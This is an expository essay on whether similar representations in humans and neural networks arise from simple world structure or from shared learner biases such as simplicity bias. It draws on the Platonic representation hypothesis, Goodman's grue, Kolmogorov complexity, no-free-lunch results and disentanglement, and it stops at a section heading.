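# Whether World Structure and Learner Bias Can Be Separated as Explanations of Convergence

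## What is converging, and what are the two explanations?

In the study of minds and machine learning, *convergence* is the tendency of learners that developed separately to arrive at similar concepts or internal descriptions of things. People who have never met sort animals into much the same kinds, and neural networks that different teams trained on different data treat many of the same inputs as alike. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the world has simple structure, which any capable learner will find. The other is that the learners resemble one another, above all in preferring simple solutions, and so settle on the same answer where the data allow several. These explanations may not be rivals, since convergence may need both.

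Here, a *learner* is any system that forms a model from data, whether a person, an animal or a neural network. Two children who grow up in different towns and never meet the same dog both acquire a concept of "dog" that covers bulldogs and border collies. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that this concept isn't tied to words or pictures, since seeing a real dog run past can bring back a story about dogs. The concept is an *abstraction*, a summary that keeps some information (it barks, it may bite) and discards the rest (this dog's weight, the mud on its left paw). The temperature of a gas is also an abstraction, since it keeps the average energy of the molecules' motion and discards their positions.

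Both children formed this concept partly because of what dogs are like. An animal that barks nearly always has fur, four legs and a taste for meat, and these traits went together before any child looked. Regularities like these, which exist in the environment or the data regardless of which learner is exposed to them, are *world structure*. But world structure doesn't fully explain why the children agree. After a dozen examples, a child could conclude that "dog" means an animal of that sort, or that it means an animal of that sort until next Tuesday and a bicycle after that. Both conclusions fit everything the child has seen, but children never draw the second. Whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the data equally well is its *inductive bias*. One such bias is a *simplicity bias*, a preference for solutions with short descriptions in some language. The two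 children have similar eyes and brains and so share much of their bias, which makes their agreement about dogs evidence of both world structure and shared bias.

The counterpart of the child's concept is harder to see in a neural network. Researchers can inspect a *representation*, the internal values that the network assigns to an input and then computes with. It is usually a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron in a layer. The lists from two networks can't be compared entry by entry, because the twelfth neuron in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other. Researchers therefore compare what Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University, speaking to Quanta Magazine, called "the similarity of similarities". For example, they can feed the words "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish" into two language models and check which words have representations that are close together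 in each. In both models, "cat" will probably be close to "dog" and "jellyfish" far away, but whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "wolf" may well differ between them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the explanation from the world is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. It makes two claims. The first is about the world, which Wentworth says "abstracts well". He means that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so it can be stated with far fewer numbers. For example, a box of gas holds an astronomical number of molecules, but someone across the room who wonders whether the box will burst needs to know little more than its pressure. Wentworth adds that these summaries are exactly the high-level concepts that people typically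 use. The second claim is about learners. It holds that these abstractions are natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will come to reason with approximately the same ones.

Either claim could be true without the other. The world might admit compact summaries while learners with different goals or limits used different ones, or while a learner with an enormous memory used none. Learners might also converge where the world offers no favoured summary. Many peoples have picked out the figure of Orion, although its stars lie hundreds of light-years apart in depth. They form a figure only from roughly where we stand, and for eyes that group bright points as ours do. Convergence alone therefore does not establish the claim about the world. Anyone using it as evidence for that claim first has to rule out that the learners agree, as with Orion, because they share a vantage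 point or a way of perceiving.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In machine learning, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language models and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world."

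Huh and colleagues suggested three mechanisms. Their multitask hypothesis is that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so every added task or batch of data shrinks the set of workable solutions. Their capacity hypothesis is that if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it, so two large networks will both find it where two small ones would have ended up with different substitutes. But a larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, many of them needlessly complicated, and the capacity hypothesis doesn't explain why it would avoid those. The simplicity bias hypothesis offers an explanation, which is that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and larger networks do so more strongly. Some of this bias comes from penalties that engineers add on purpose, but some appears without them. When it comes from the training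 procedure rather than the written objective, researchers call it *implicit regularization*.

The simplicity bias is clearly a fact about learners. The other two mechanisms look more like facts about the world, but they also depend on the learner, because people choose the tasks and large networks converge on one optimum only if their training objectives have nearly the same optimum. Huh and colleagues explicitly rely on both the world and the learner when they describe the endpoint of convergence. They write that the shared representation might be relatively simple, assuming scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple, and that this would fit the networks' simplicity bias. Without simple laws, a shared simplicity bias could still make networks converge, but on a common mistake. Simple laws would also do little for learners that preferred elaborate models.

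The paper also contains a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality records every event without losing anything, so that events and observations match one to one. Now take a contrastive learner, a kind of network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity that it assigns to observations *a* and *b* (the dot product of their two lists of numbers) approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

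log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

This quantity measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If images and text both record events one-to-one, they preserve the probabilities of those events, so a model trained on images and a model trained on text arrive at the same table of similarities. In this argument, the world supplies the probabilities and the shared objective turns them into a representation. Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They found that a layout built from how often colours occur together in photographs and another taken from language models both roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. They concede that the proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information, which excludes cases such as a caption of a solar eclipse.

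### How much convergence there is

In 2024, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models of varied design and training by how many tasks in a standard battery they could handle, and found that the more competent models resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model, and for its caption the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The alignment score is the average share of the ten that matched. It runs from 0 to 1, and chance gives about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment under a lot of noise or poor alignment with most of the difference still to explain.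 Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who advised three of the four authors and thinks they are wrong, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carry very similar information by design, which most data do not.

Work published in 2026 has narrowed this finding without overturning it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that wide networks look more alike by chance on many measures, and that deep ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, and corrected for it. Measures of overall geometry then largely lost their upward trend (for one standard measure, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45), while the overlap of near neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. In *Back into Plato's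 Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replied in effect that the nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are not very near. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between images and text at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although pairs of models within one modality stayed at 0.35 or above and the overlap within the nearest 1% of the collection held steady. They also found that recent language models no longer gain alignment in step with their scores on reasoning tests. In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the question of which items are related from the question of how far apart they are. The researchers linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, and found that models share such links across the whole collection as well as nearby. When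 they also required the distances to match, at a moderate strictness, only about 6% of that agreement remained, and the trend with model size flattened. Partial agreement about which things broadly belong together has therefore held up, but agreement on exact distances is much weaker, as is agreement between images and text on fine detail.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction of Gröger and colleagues can itself erase a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. At a fixed layer, the trend in overall geometry kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also attribute the collapse in the larger collections at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it as a collection grows. About 88% of the shared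 links that You and colleagues treat as global structure join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that result adds less than it seemed to.

Alignment also depends on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models against a recent vision model. With detailed human-written captions, alignment rose with performance on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.66). With the Wikipedia captions, the correlation was 0.46. On the detailed captions the vision-language score passed 0.3, against roughly 0.5 for two models of the same modality. A pair of recent models that they examined layer by layer on the old Wikipedia set still peaked at 0.143, so the higher score should not be read as a doubling since 2024. There is also some evidence from outside vision and language. Imperial College London's *Imperial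 study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently developed models of how atoms interact organise atomic environments in strikingly similar ways, despite differences in design and data.

### Three positions

Wentworth holds that this partial convergence comes mostly from the world, because the world contains compact summaries that very different learners will find. Harwood attributes it mostly to similarities among the learners. A third view is that the question of which matters more is badly posed, because convergence needs both a world with structure and learners disposed to pick that structure up.

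Nobody disputes that the learners in these experiments are alike. Huh and colleagues warn that researchers share preferences, often aim for human-like performance, and favour designs that run well on available hardware, any of which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a small comparison of language models, found that a model's architectural family predicted alignment better than its training organisation or data source. This is only modest evidence for learner bias, since architectural families also tend to go with particular data and tasks.

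The third view has gained some formal support. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) describe a representation as a shared signal plus noise from scarce data. The signal is which attributes an object has, and each model weights and encodes those attributes in its own way, depending on its architecture and training. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the rest consistently raised alignment, as expected if part of the difference between models is bias that these steps remove. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove convergence for an idealized family of networks that learn by giving similar representations to paired inputs. Networks trained separately on different modalities reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if the modalities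 depict the same world without loss, the training pairs connect the same states of that world, and the training problem has a single best solution apart from rotations. A shared world is not sufficient for this result, because if the pairs differ between modalities, the theorem only limits how far apart the representations can be.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of pairs matters. A text network of 109 million parameters, trained to treat several descriptions of one image as alike, scored 0.184 on the 2024 benchmark, while the best language model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. Both kinds of network were trained on text about the same world, but the texts differed, as did what training rewarded the networks for treating as similar, so the comparison is not clean. In a further test with identical texts and the same network design, training on paired descriptions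 still gave a higher score.

### Why the answer matters

The two explanations lead to different predictions about learners that do not yet exist. The networks in the studies above belong to a few design families and were trained by related methods on heavily overlapping data. If their convergence comes from the world, it should extend to any capable system that learns from the same world, even one with a very different design. If it comes from a shared bias, it should extend only to learners with that bias, and studying more of those learners will not show where the convergence ends.

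Convergence matters to AI safety research because much of that research depends on interpreting the internals of networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that work, distinguishes weak universality, in which models come to implement the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their representations also converge. Under strong universality, detailed findings about one model should carry over more readily to the next. People still might not be able to understand the shared representations, however. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two systems converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. Wentworth's hypothesis would make this unlikely for the concepts that matter most, since it holds that people and machines are among the learners that find the same summaries.

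Anyone who claims that an abstraction is natural has to specify a *learner class*, the set of learners the claim is meant to cover. "Networks like those of 2026" is one class, and the evidence for partial convergence within it is fairly good. A safety argument usually needs a wider class that includes systems nobody has built, and only the explanation from world structure gives reason to expect convergence there.

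## Can a world be simple independently of who describes it?

The explanation from world structure works only if the world is simple in a way that a learner of unfamiliar design would also recognize. But people usually measure simplicity by the length of a description, and every description is in some language. If each language gave short descriptions to different things, "the world has simple structure" would mean only that our language can describe the world briefly, and the explanation from world structure would become the explanation from shared bias.

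### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its standard form in 1955. A thing is *grue* if it is green and first examined before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue, because it was examined before 2030. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. But an emerald first examined in 2031 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

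Whether green or grue needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. The date in grue's definition therefore doesn't show that grue is more contrived than green. Goodman argues this with a partner term, *bleen*, for things that are blue and first examined before 2030, or else green and not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define green as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The definitions have the same form and length in both directions, so logic alone gives no reason to call green the simpler one.

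### Counting bits

Computer scientists have a measure of simplicity that looks less dependent on vocabulary. Take a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can imitate any other computer when it has suitable instructions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols *s* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes *U* output *s*:

K_U(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program does much better than listing them. The computer plays the part of the language here, and choosing another one, *V*, might seem to change everything. The *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found in the 1960s, limits the damage. For every string *s*,

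| K_U(s) − K_V(s) | ≤ c(U, V)

where the constant *c* depends on the two computers and not on the string. To see why, take any program for *V* and put in front of it a fixed piece of code that makes *U* imitate *V*. The length of that code is the most that moving from *V* to *U* can cost, and a similar piece of code covers the move back.

Kolmogorov expected the constant to be modest. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his view that reasonable choices will give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique. But Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that the range of possible constants is large enough to play a major role in practice. How much the constant matters depends on what is being measured, since a few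 hundred bits are negligible for a novel but decisive for a sentence.

Solomonoff turned this measure into a rule for prediction, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability (its probability before any data arrive) of roughly 2^(−K). Suppose that two hypotheses are equally long on *U*, but that one of them is 20 bits longer on *V*. Their prior odds are even on *U*, and 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, on *V*. Evidence can undo this. An observation carries one bit of evidence for a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes it twice as probable as the rival does, so twenty such observations multiply the odds by 2²⁰ and bring the two level again. (In the worst case the switch lengthens one hypothesis by 20 bits and shortens the other by 20, and then it takes forty.)

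This remedy does not help us choose between green and grue. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every emerald examined so far, so even a million such emeralds provide no evidence for one over the other. The difference in length is also small. In English, the grue hypothesis is longer mainly because it has to name a date, and picking out one day in a century takes about 15 bits. That is far less than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected description lengths to differ between reasonable computers.

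In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) makes the same point with programs. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever also requires a counter. On a "gruesome" computer, which has different basic operations, the second sequence has the shorter program. A predictor based on that computer can expect a one after ten zeros.

Defenders of Solomonoff's rule reply that predictors based on any two given computers converge with enough data. This is true, but *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein 2020) shows that for any finite body of data, some universal language will rank the surviving hypotheses in whatever order one likes. For example, the first emerald of 2030 may refute the grue hypothesis, but a version with a switch in 2040 will still fit. Neth adds that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so any actual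 learner has to approximate it, and computable approximations do not always converge. The convergence theorem therefore does not guarantee that two actual learners with different languages will end up agreeing.

### The search for a neutral computer

The problem would disappear if one universal computer were privileged, since everyone could then measure simplicity on that one. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out that complexity depends only on what a computer outputs for each input, so choosing a computer amounts to choosing an encoding scheme. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is intuitively natural than that a machine is. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to use a proof instead of relying on intuition.

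Müller starts from an ordinary computer and a string *s* of a million coin tosses. He then builds a second computer that outputs *s* when its program is the single digit 0, and that behaves like the ordinary computer on whatever follows an initial 1. The second computer is also universal, and on it *s* has a complexity of one bit. Müller tries to explain why this looks rigged with the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. The rigged computer needs only the initial 1 to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs the whole of *s* to imitate the rigged one. Müller therefore considers a random walk among all universal computers, where each step feeds a random bit to the current computer and moves to the computer that it then imitates. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, those shares would rank computers by naturalness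 without anyone having to choose.

The walk does not settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk has a real chance of following the chain forever. Some restricted sets of computers do give stable shares. But relabelling all the outputs of such a set by any computable scheme produces another set with stable shares, and there is no reason to prefer the original labels. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. To talk about the complexity of its exact state, someone has to encode the state as a string, perhaps with positions before velocities or the other way round, and changing the encoding is a relabelling of this kind.

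He concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constant must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction. The wider conclusion rests on the argument about relabelling, which is persuasive: a rival method would have to treat some labels as the right ones from the start. Swapping positions and velocities takes only a short program, so it changes complexities very little. A relabelling that makes simple things look very complicated must itself be long, but only as measured in the language we started with.

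Delahaye and Zenil propose to look for models of computation that produce similar distributions of outputs, and to infer from this agreement that the models are natural. This repeats the inference that learners converge because of how the world is structured, and it has the same weakness as in the case of Orion. The distributions may be similar because people with similar tastes devised the models.

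Muhlstein concludes, more radically, that simplicity is a by-product of earlier learning. He argues that whichever universal language serves as the default will come out as the simplest, because all the others need an interpreter, which adds to their complexity. In his view, later learners start from beliefs passed down through evolution, culture and science, and we call simple whatever this inherited bias favours. He compares fitting a line, y = Ax + b, with fitting a parabola of fixed width, y = x² + Ax + b. Each has two adjustable numbers, and the traditional measures he considers rate them as equally complex, so only knowledge of the subject can favour one of them.

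Natural selection explains why our sense of simplicity works fairly well and why people share it, but not why we prefer green to grue. Selection could have removed animals whose colour concepts switched over in the year 1500, because they would have made mistakes then. A switch in 2030 has not yet harmed anyone, so selection could not have acted against it. If people still sort by green, something other than past success must be responsible.

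### Regularity for whom?

*Why does generalization work?* (Soto, 2024) applies a similar argument to physics and includes the observer in what the physics has to describe. Physicists distinguish the microstate of a system, such as the exact position and velocity of every particle, from its macrostate, a bucket of microstates that are alike in some respect, such as pressure. A way of sorting microstates into buckets is a *coarse-graining*. We might justify tracking pressure because it is easy to derive from temperature, or because it helps us predict whether a person in the room will survive, but temperature and survival are themselves coarse-grained. Once we have one set of buckets, we have good reason to add others that fit it, but the microstates alone give us no reason to prefer any set.

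A human being is also a pattern at the level of macrostates, since we stay alive while our particles constantly move about. We can easily measure pressure, and pressure can easily kill us. Soto attributes both facts to the large amount of information that the macrostates for pressure share with the macrostates for being alive. For the same reason, the exact position of one electron is hard for us to discover and almost never matters to us. An observer will therefore find the world regular in the respects that match its own make-up, which Soto calls close to a tautology. A universe that looks like noise to us might then hold any number of observers, each tracking its own counterpart of pressure in a coarse-graining that we can't read. Even in a simulation of our own universe, if someone shuffled all the spatial positions, we might no longer notice molecules, or that things affect their neighbours.

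The point about pressure is sound. The step to noisy universes holds for some of them and fails for others, and the invariance theorem shows which. If a universe is a scrambled version of a regular one and a short program would unscramble it, then it has a short description in our language too, even if we never find it, and it could contain observers that we would miss. A reader of the post suggested the example of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting them, and Soto accepted it. But if the history of a universe has no description much shorter than itself, changing the language can shorten its shortest description by at most the constant. Apart from the averages that all random sequences share, an observer could find patterns there only with a decoding key about as long as the patterns it found.

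Another reader objected that such a key might be too big for the universe. Soto, who also put the challenge about observers to Wentworth, replied that any limit on the key's complexity would be arbitrary. That may be a fair defence of a thesis about which observers exist, but it doesn't help with convergence, because a learner has to store its key somewhere. A third reader asked for a toy universe with two sets of lasting patterns, where we could learn almost nothing about one set from the other, excluding the trivial case of two separate worlds side by side. Soto described what the example would need, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

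### Natural properties

The most direct reply to Goodman is that some properties are objectively better than others. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so merely sharing properties does not make things alike. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority as *natural properties*, which make the things that share them resemble each other and matter to what those things can cause. Being negatively charged is a good candidate, but being either negatively charged or part of a spoon is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis ranked the naturalness of other properties by how short and simple their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is presumably more natural than grue, because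 the definition of grue has to include green, blue and a date.

Lewis pointed out that a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. For any theory, however messy, we can introduce a predicate *F* that applies to everything in the worlds where the theory is true, and to nothing else. The whole theory can then be stated in the single axiom "everything is *F*". If any vocabulary is allowed, every theory is therefore as simple as a theory can be. To avoid this, Lewis requires that the basic words in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties.

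The remedy works if there are such properties. Lewis argues for them mainly because they help explain laws, causation and meaning. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some philosophers have embraced the idea enthusiastically, while others think it a grave mistake. Even if everyone agreed on a list of these properties, the length of a definition would still depend on grammar as well as vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* concede that the permitted ways of building complex predicates may significantly affect the ranking.

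The theory poses a harder problem for explaining convergence because it doesn't say how a learner would come to use natural properties. Lewis denies that we are built to take a special interest in them. He holds that when a person's behaviour fits several interpretations, the correct one attributes the more natural thoughts, because this is part of what it is to have those thoughts. On this account, when an interpreter finds that two people both think in terms of green, some of the agreement comes from the interpreter's prior preference for natural thoughts.

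### The argument from physics

Lewis left it to physics to discover which properties are natural. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) use physics to explain how neural networks of practical size can work at all. A table with the probability of "cat" for every possible greyscale image of a million pixels would need 256 to the power of a million entries, but networks with millions of parameters or fewer classify such images quite well. They argue that this is possible because the data we care about come from processes that take few numbers to describe.

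Lin and colleagues describe a probability distribution *p* by its Hamiltonian, which they define as −ln *p*. In physics, the Hamiltonian gives the energy of each state, and it is usually a polynomial of low degree, between 2 and 4. The Hamiltonians of physics are also local, so that each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, and they have symmetries, so that the same law holds at every place or time. These properties greatly reduce the number of coefficients needed. For a recording of air pressure at *n* successive moments, a Hamiltonian of degree 2 has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for a thousand moments. If only neighbouring moments interact, Lin and colleagues count 2*n*, or 2,000. If the law is also the same at every moment, three remain.

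But whether a law has these features depends on the variables used to state it. A quadratic in *x* becomes a polynomial of degree six in *y* if x = y³. Lin and colleagues accept this, writing that if we observe only generic functions of the variables, "the result will generally be a mess", and that an arbitrary transformation of local variables makes them non-local. Even a very simple system can look complicated to someone who sees only some of its variables.

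Physicists have found variables in which the laws are short. Any laws could be made short if the translation from our observations into the variables could be arbitrarily long, so the length of the translation has to be counted too. The total still seems tiny compared with the data. Lin and colleagues count 32 parameters in the standard model of particle physics, and hold that these define the whole distribution of galaxy images. A learner that began with scrambled variables could learn the translation once and use the short laws from then on. But it might not be able to find the translation, since even a short one can be very hard to work out, as in cryptography.

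### The price of scrambled categories

A commenter on Soto's post argues that scrambled categories also take more resources to use. If the visible spectrum runs from 400 to 800 nanometres in one-nanometre steps, "red" is roughly the range above 600, and its two endpoints take about 9 bits each to specify. If another observer's "red" is an arbitrary collection of wavelengths that includes 505, 780 and 402, specifying it takes about 400 bits, one for each step. It also requires much more precise measurements. An eye with an error of 20 nanometres will still recognise most red things, but with the scrambled category it could do little better than guess. The commenter adds that precision uses bits and that bits require energy, citing Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That minimum is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so the energy argument is weak by itself,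 and the need for precise measurement is a much stronger deterrent.

Soto's defenders could reply that the wavelengths 505 and 780 might look adjacent to somebody else. The commenter anticipates this and asks why they would. A fuller answer is that neighbouring wavelengths behave alike in many separate processes. A prism bends them by similar amounts, a pigment that absorbs one usually absorbs the other, and a cooling iron bar fades smoothly from yellow to red. An observer who reorders the spectrum has to reorder all of these as well, or account for the mismatch each time it comes up. Reordering everything consistently would change only the names.

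This test also distinguishes green from grue. A machine that sorts stones by whether they are green needs only the light from each stone. One that sorts them by whether they are grue also needs the date, or a record of when someone first examined the stone, because it has to respond differently to the same light. If its clock stops, it will fail on stones first examined after 2030, whatever words its builders use. The devices therefore differ in what they need, even though Goodman's definitions are symmetrical. A defender of grue could redescribe the light and the clocks as well, but this again would only change the names.

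None of this proves that the emeralds of 2031 will be green, since a category that takes few resources to use can still lead to false predictions. But learners can converge without being right. Any learner made of ordinary matter would need more resources to sort another way, which is enough to explain why they would all sort by green.

### What survives a change of language

Some claims about the world do not depend on the language used to describe it. If one universal computer can generate a sequence, every other can too. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that Solomonoff's rule does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses, and that its apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of this kind about computability. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that even this approach does not produce a universal predictor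 that meets two plausible demands of computability. Long records also remain compressible under a modest change of language. If a billion bits of sensor data shrink to a million in our language, they shrink to within a few hundred bits of that in any language that differs from ours by Kolmogorov's modest constant. Renaming things does not change how often they occur together, so it leaves the table of similarities in Huh and colleagues' argument unchanged.

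Changing the description language can reverse the ranking of two short hypotheses that fit the same data, if their lengths differ by less than the constant that bounds the effect of the change. Green and grue are such a pair. Calling a law local or low in degree is also meaningful only after someone has specified the variables. Similarly, Huh and colleagues' table requires a decision about what counts as an event before anything can have a probability, and the theory of natural latents begins from a given choice of variables.

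The natural abstraction hypothesis falls between these cases. Wentworth's claim that only a little information about a system matters far away from it relies on a notion of distance, and would be false in a language that shuffled all the positions. But physical interactions depend on distance whatever language describes them, and a physical learner with imprecise sensors and limited memory does worse if it ignores distance. For such learners, the world's simplicity is more than a matter of vocabulary, although it constrains them only because they have limits. Those limits make categories like the scrambled red impractical, but many practical categories remain, and physics does not determine which of them a learner uses.

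## Can data alone fix what a learner comes to represent?

Physics leaves open many practical ways of sorting the world, but enough data might settle which one a learner uses. We need to distinguish the learner's predictions, which are the outputs it gives for each input, from the representations it uses to compute them. Two learners can make all the same predictions using different representations.

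### Predictions for unseen inputs

Suppose a learner has to sort strings of three binary digits into class 0 and class 1. There are eight such strings, and the learner has seen the correct labels of five. The strings 000, 001 and 010 belong to class 0, and 100 and 101 belong to class 1. The learner has not seen the labels of 011, 110 and 111. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label these three, and all eight fit the known labels.

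Suppose the learner guesses 0, 1, 1 for the unseen strings, and we score this guess against each of the eight possible labellings. It gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in the last, for a total of 12 correct answers out of 24, or 50%. Guessing 1, 0, 0 or tossing a coin also scores 50%. Each unseen string has label 0 in four of the cases and label 1 in the other four, so no method of guessing can use the five labels already seen to do better.

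This is a small instance of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-class problems. Two learners can therefore fit all their shared data and disagree about everything else, as the learners that guess 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0 do. If two learners agree about the unseen strings, something other than the five labels must have made them agree.

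Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but think that its average over all labellings has little to do with practice. Weighting them equally assumes that the labels are coin tosses, and a string of coin tosses almost always has close to the maximum Kolmogorov complexity. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Given enough examples with such labels, a classifier of limited size can't do appreciably better than chance, even on the examples it has seen.

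Real labels differ from random ones, as Goldblum and colleagues show by using trained networks to compress them. If a network gives high probability to the correct labels, a short code can record them, but the description of the network has to be counted too. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small images, the code and the network description together were far shorter than the labels written out directly, which practically rules out coin tosses as the source of the labels.

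Simple data would not help a learner biased towards some other kind of data, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested the biases of neural networks. They rearranged tables on topics such as airline delays into small images and trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels in these images had no particular relation to each other. The researchers also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer.

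GPT-3 might have picked up this preference from its training text, so the more telling test used untrained language models with random weights. When these models produced strings of ten binary symbols, strings that repeat a short pattern were exponentially more likely than the others. The models had seen no data, so they can't have learned this preference from it. Repetition is only one kind of simplicity, but the result is good evidence of a bias in the learner itself.

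The reply to Wolpert needs both a simple world and a learner with a simplicity bias. In the example with eight strings, the shortest rule that fits the five labels is "the label is the first digit", which gives 0, 1, 1 for the unseen strings. If the labels really follow that rule, a learner with a simplicity bias gets all three right. From the same data, a learner that always predicts the opposite of the shortest rule gets none right. If the labels are coin tosses instead, the learner with the simplicity bias averages 50%, as any learner would.

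Learners that share a bias can agree without being right. Two learners with the same simplicity bias would both answer 0, 1, 1 in the world of coin tosses too, and would be wrong together half of the time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which image generators of different designs, trained on the same images and given the same random noise as a starting point, produced nearly identical pictures. Simon and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the designs share inductive biases. Some shared bias does seem necessary, since the noise does not determine a picture and the training images leave open what to do with new noise. The training images do, however, determine what kind of picture comes out.

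The more data a learner sees, the less its bias can affect its predictions. Once learners have seen all eight strings, all those that fit the data give the same answers, but their representations may still differ.

### The same observations from different factors

Researchers ran into this problem in the late 2010s, when many hoped that networks could discover the factors behind a set of images without labels. A *disentangled* representation represents each factor with a separate number. For pictures of a car, one number might change only with the viewing angle and another only with the car's colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find such a representation for arbitrary data without labels.

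The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose that some process makes pictures from two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each of which follows a standard bell curve. Now define two others:

u = (a + b) / √2  and  v = (a − b) / √2

*u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Anyone who knows *u* and *v* can work out *a* and *b*, so a process that starts from *u* and *v* can make exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learner that gets only the pictures cannot tell which process made them. A representation that separates *a* from *b* mixes *u* with *v*, and vice versa. Bell curves make this easy because they look the same after a rotation, but Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution.

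Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement requires inductive biases on both the models and the data sets. The biases on the models make training settle on particular solutions, and those on the data sets make these solutions match the process that generated the data. Their experiments suggested that the methods of the time did not supply enough of either. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. Later work has proved that representations do converge in some settings of this kind, but Simon and colleagues report that these proofs assume a suitable process behind the data.

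### Nearly equal predictions

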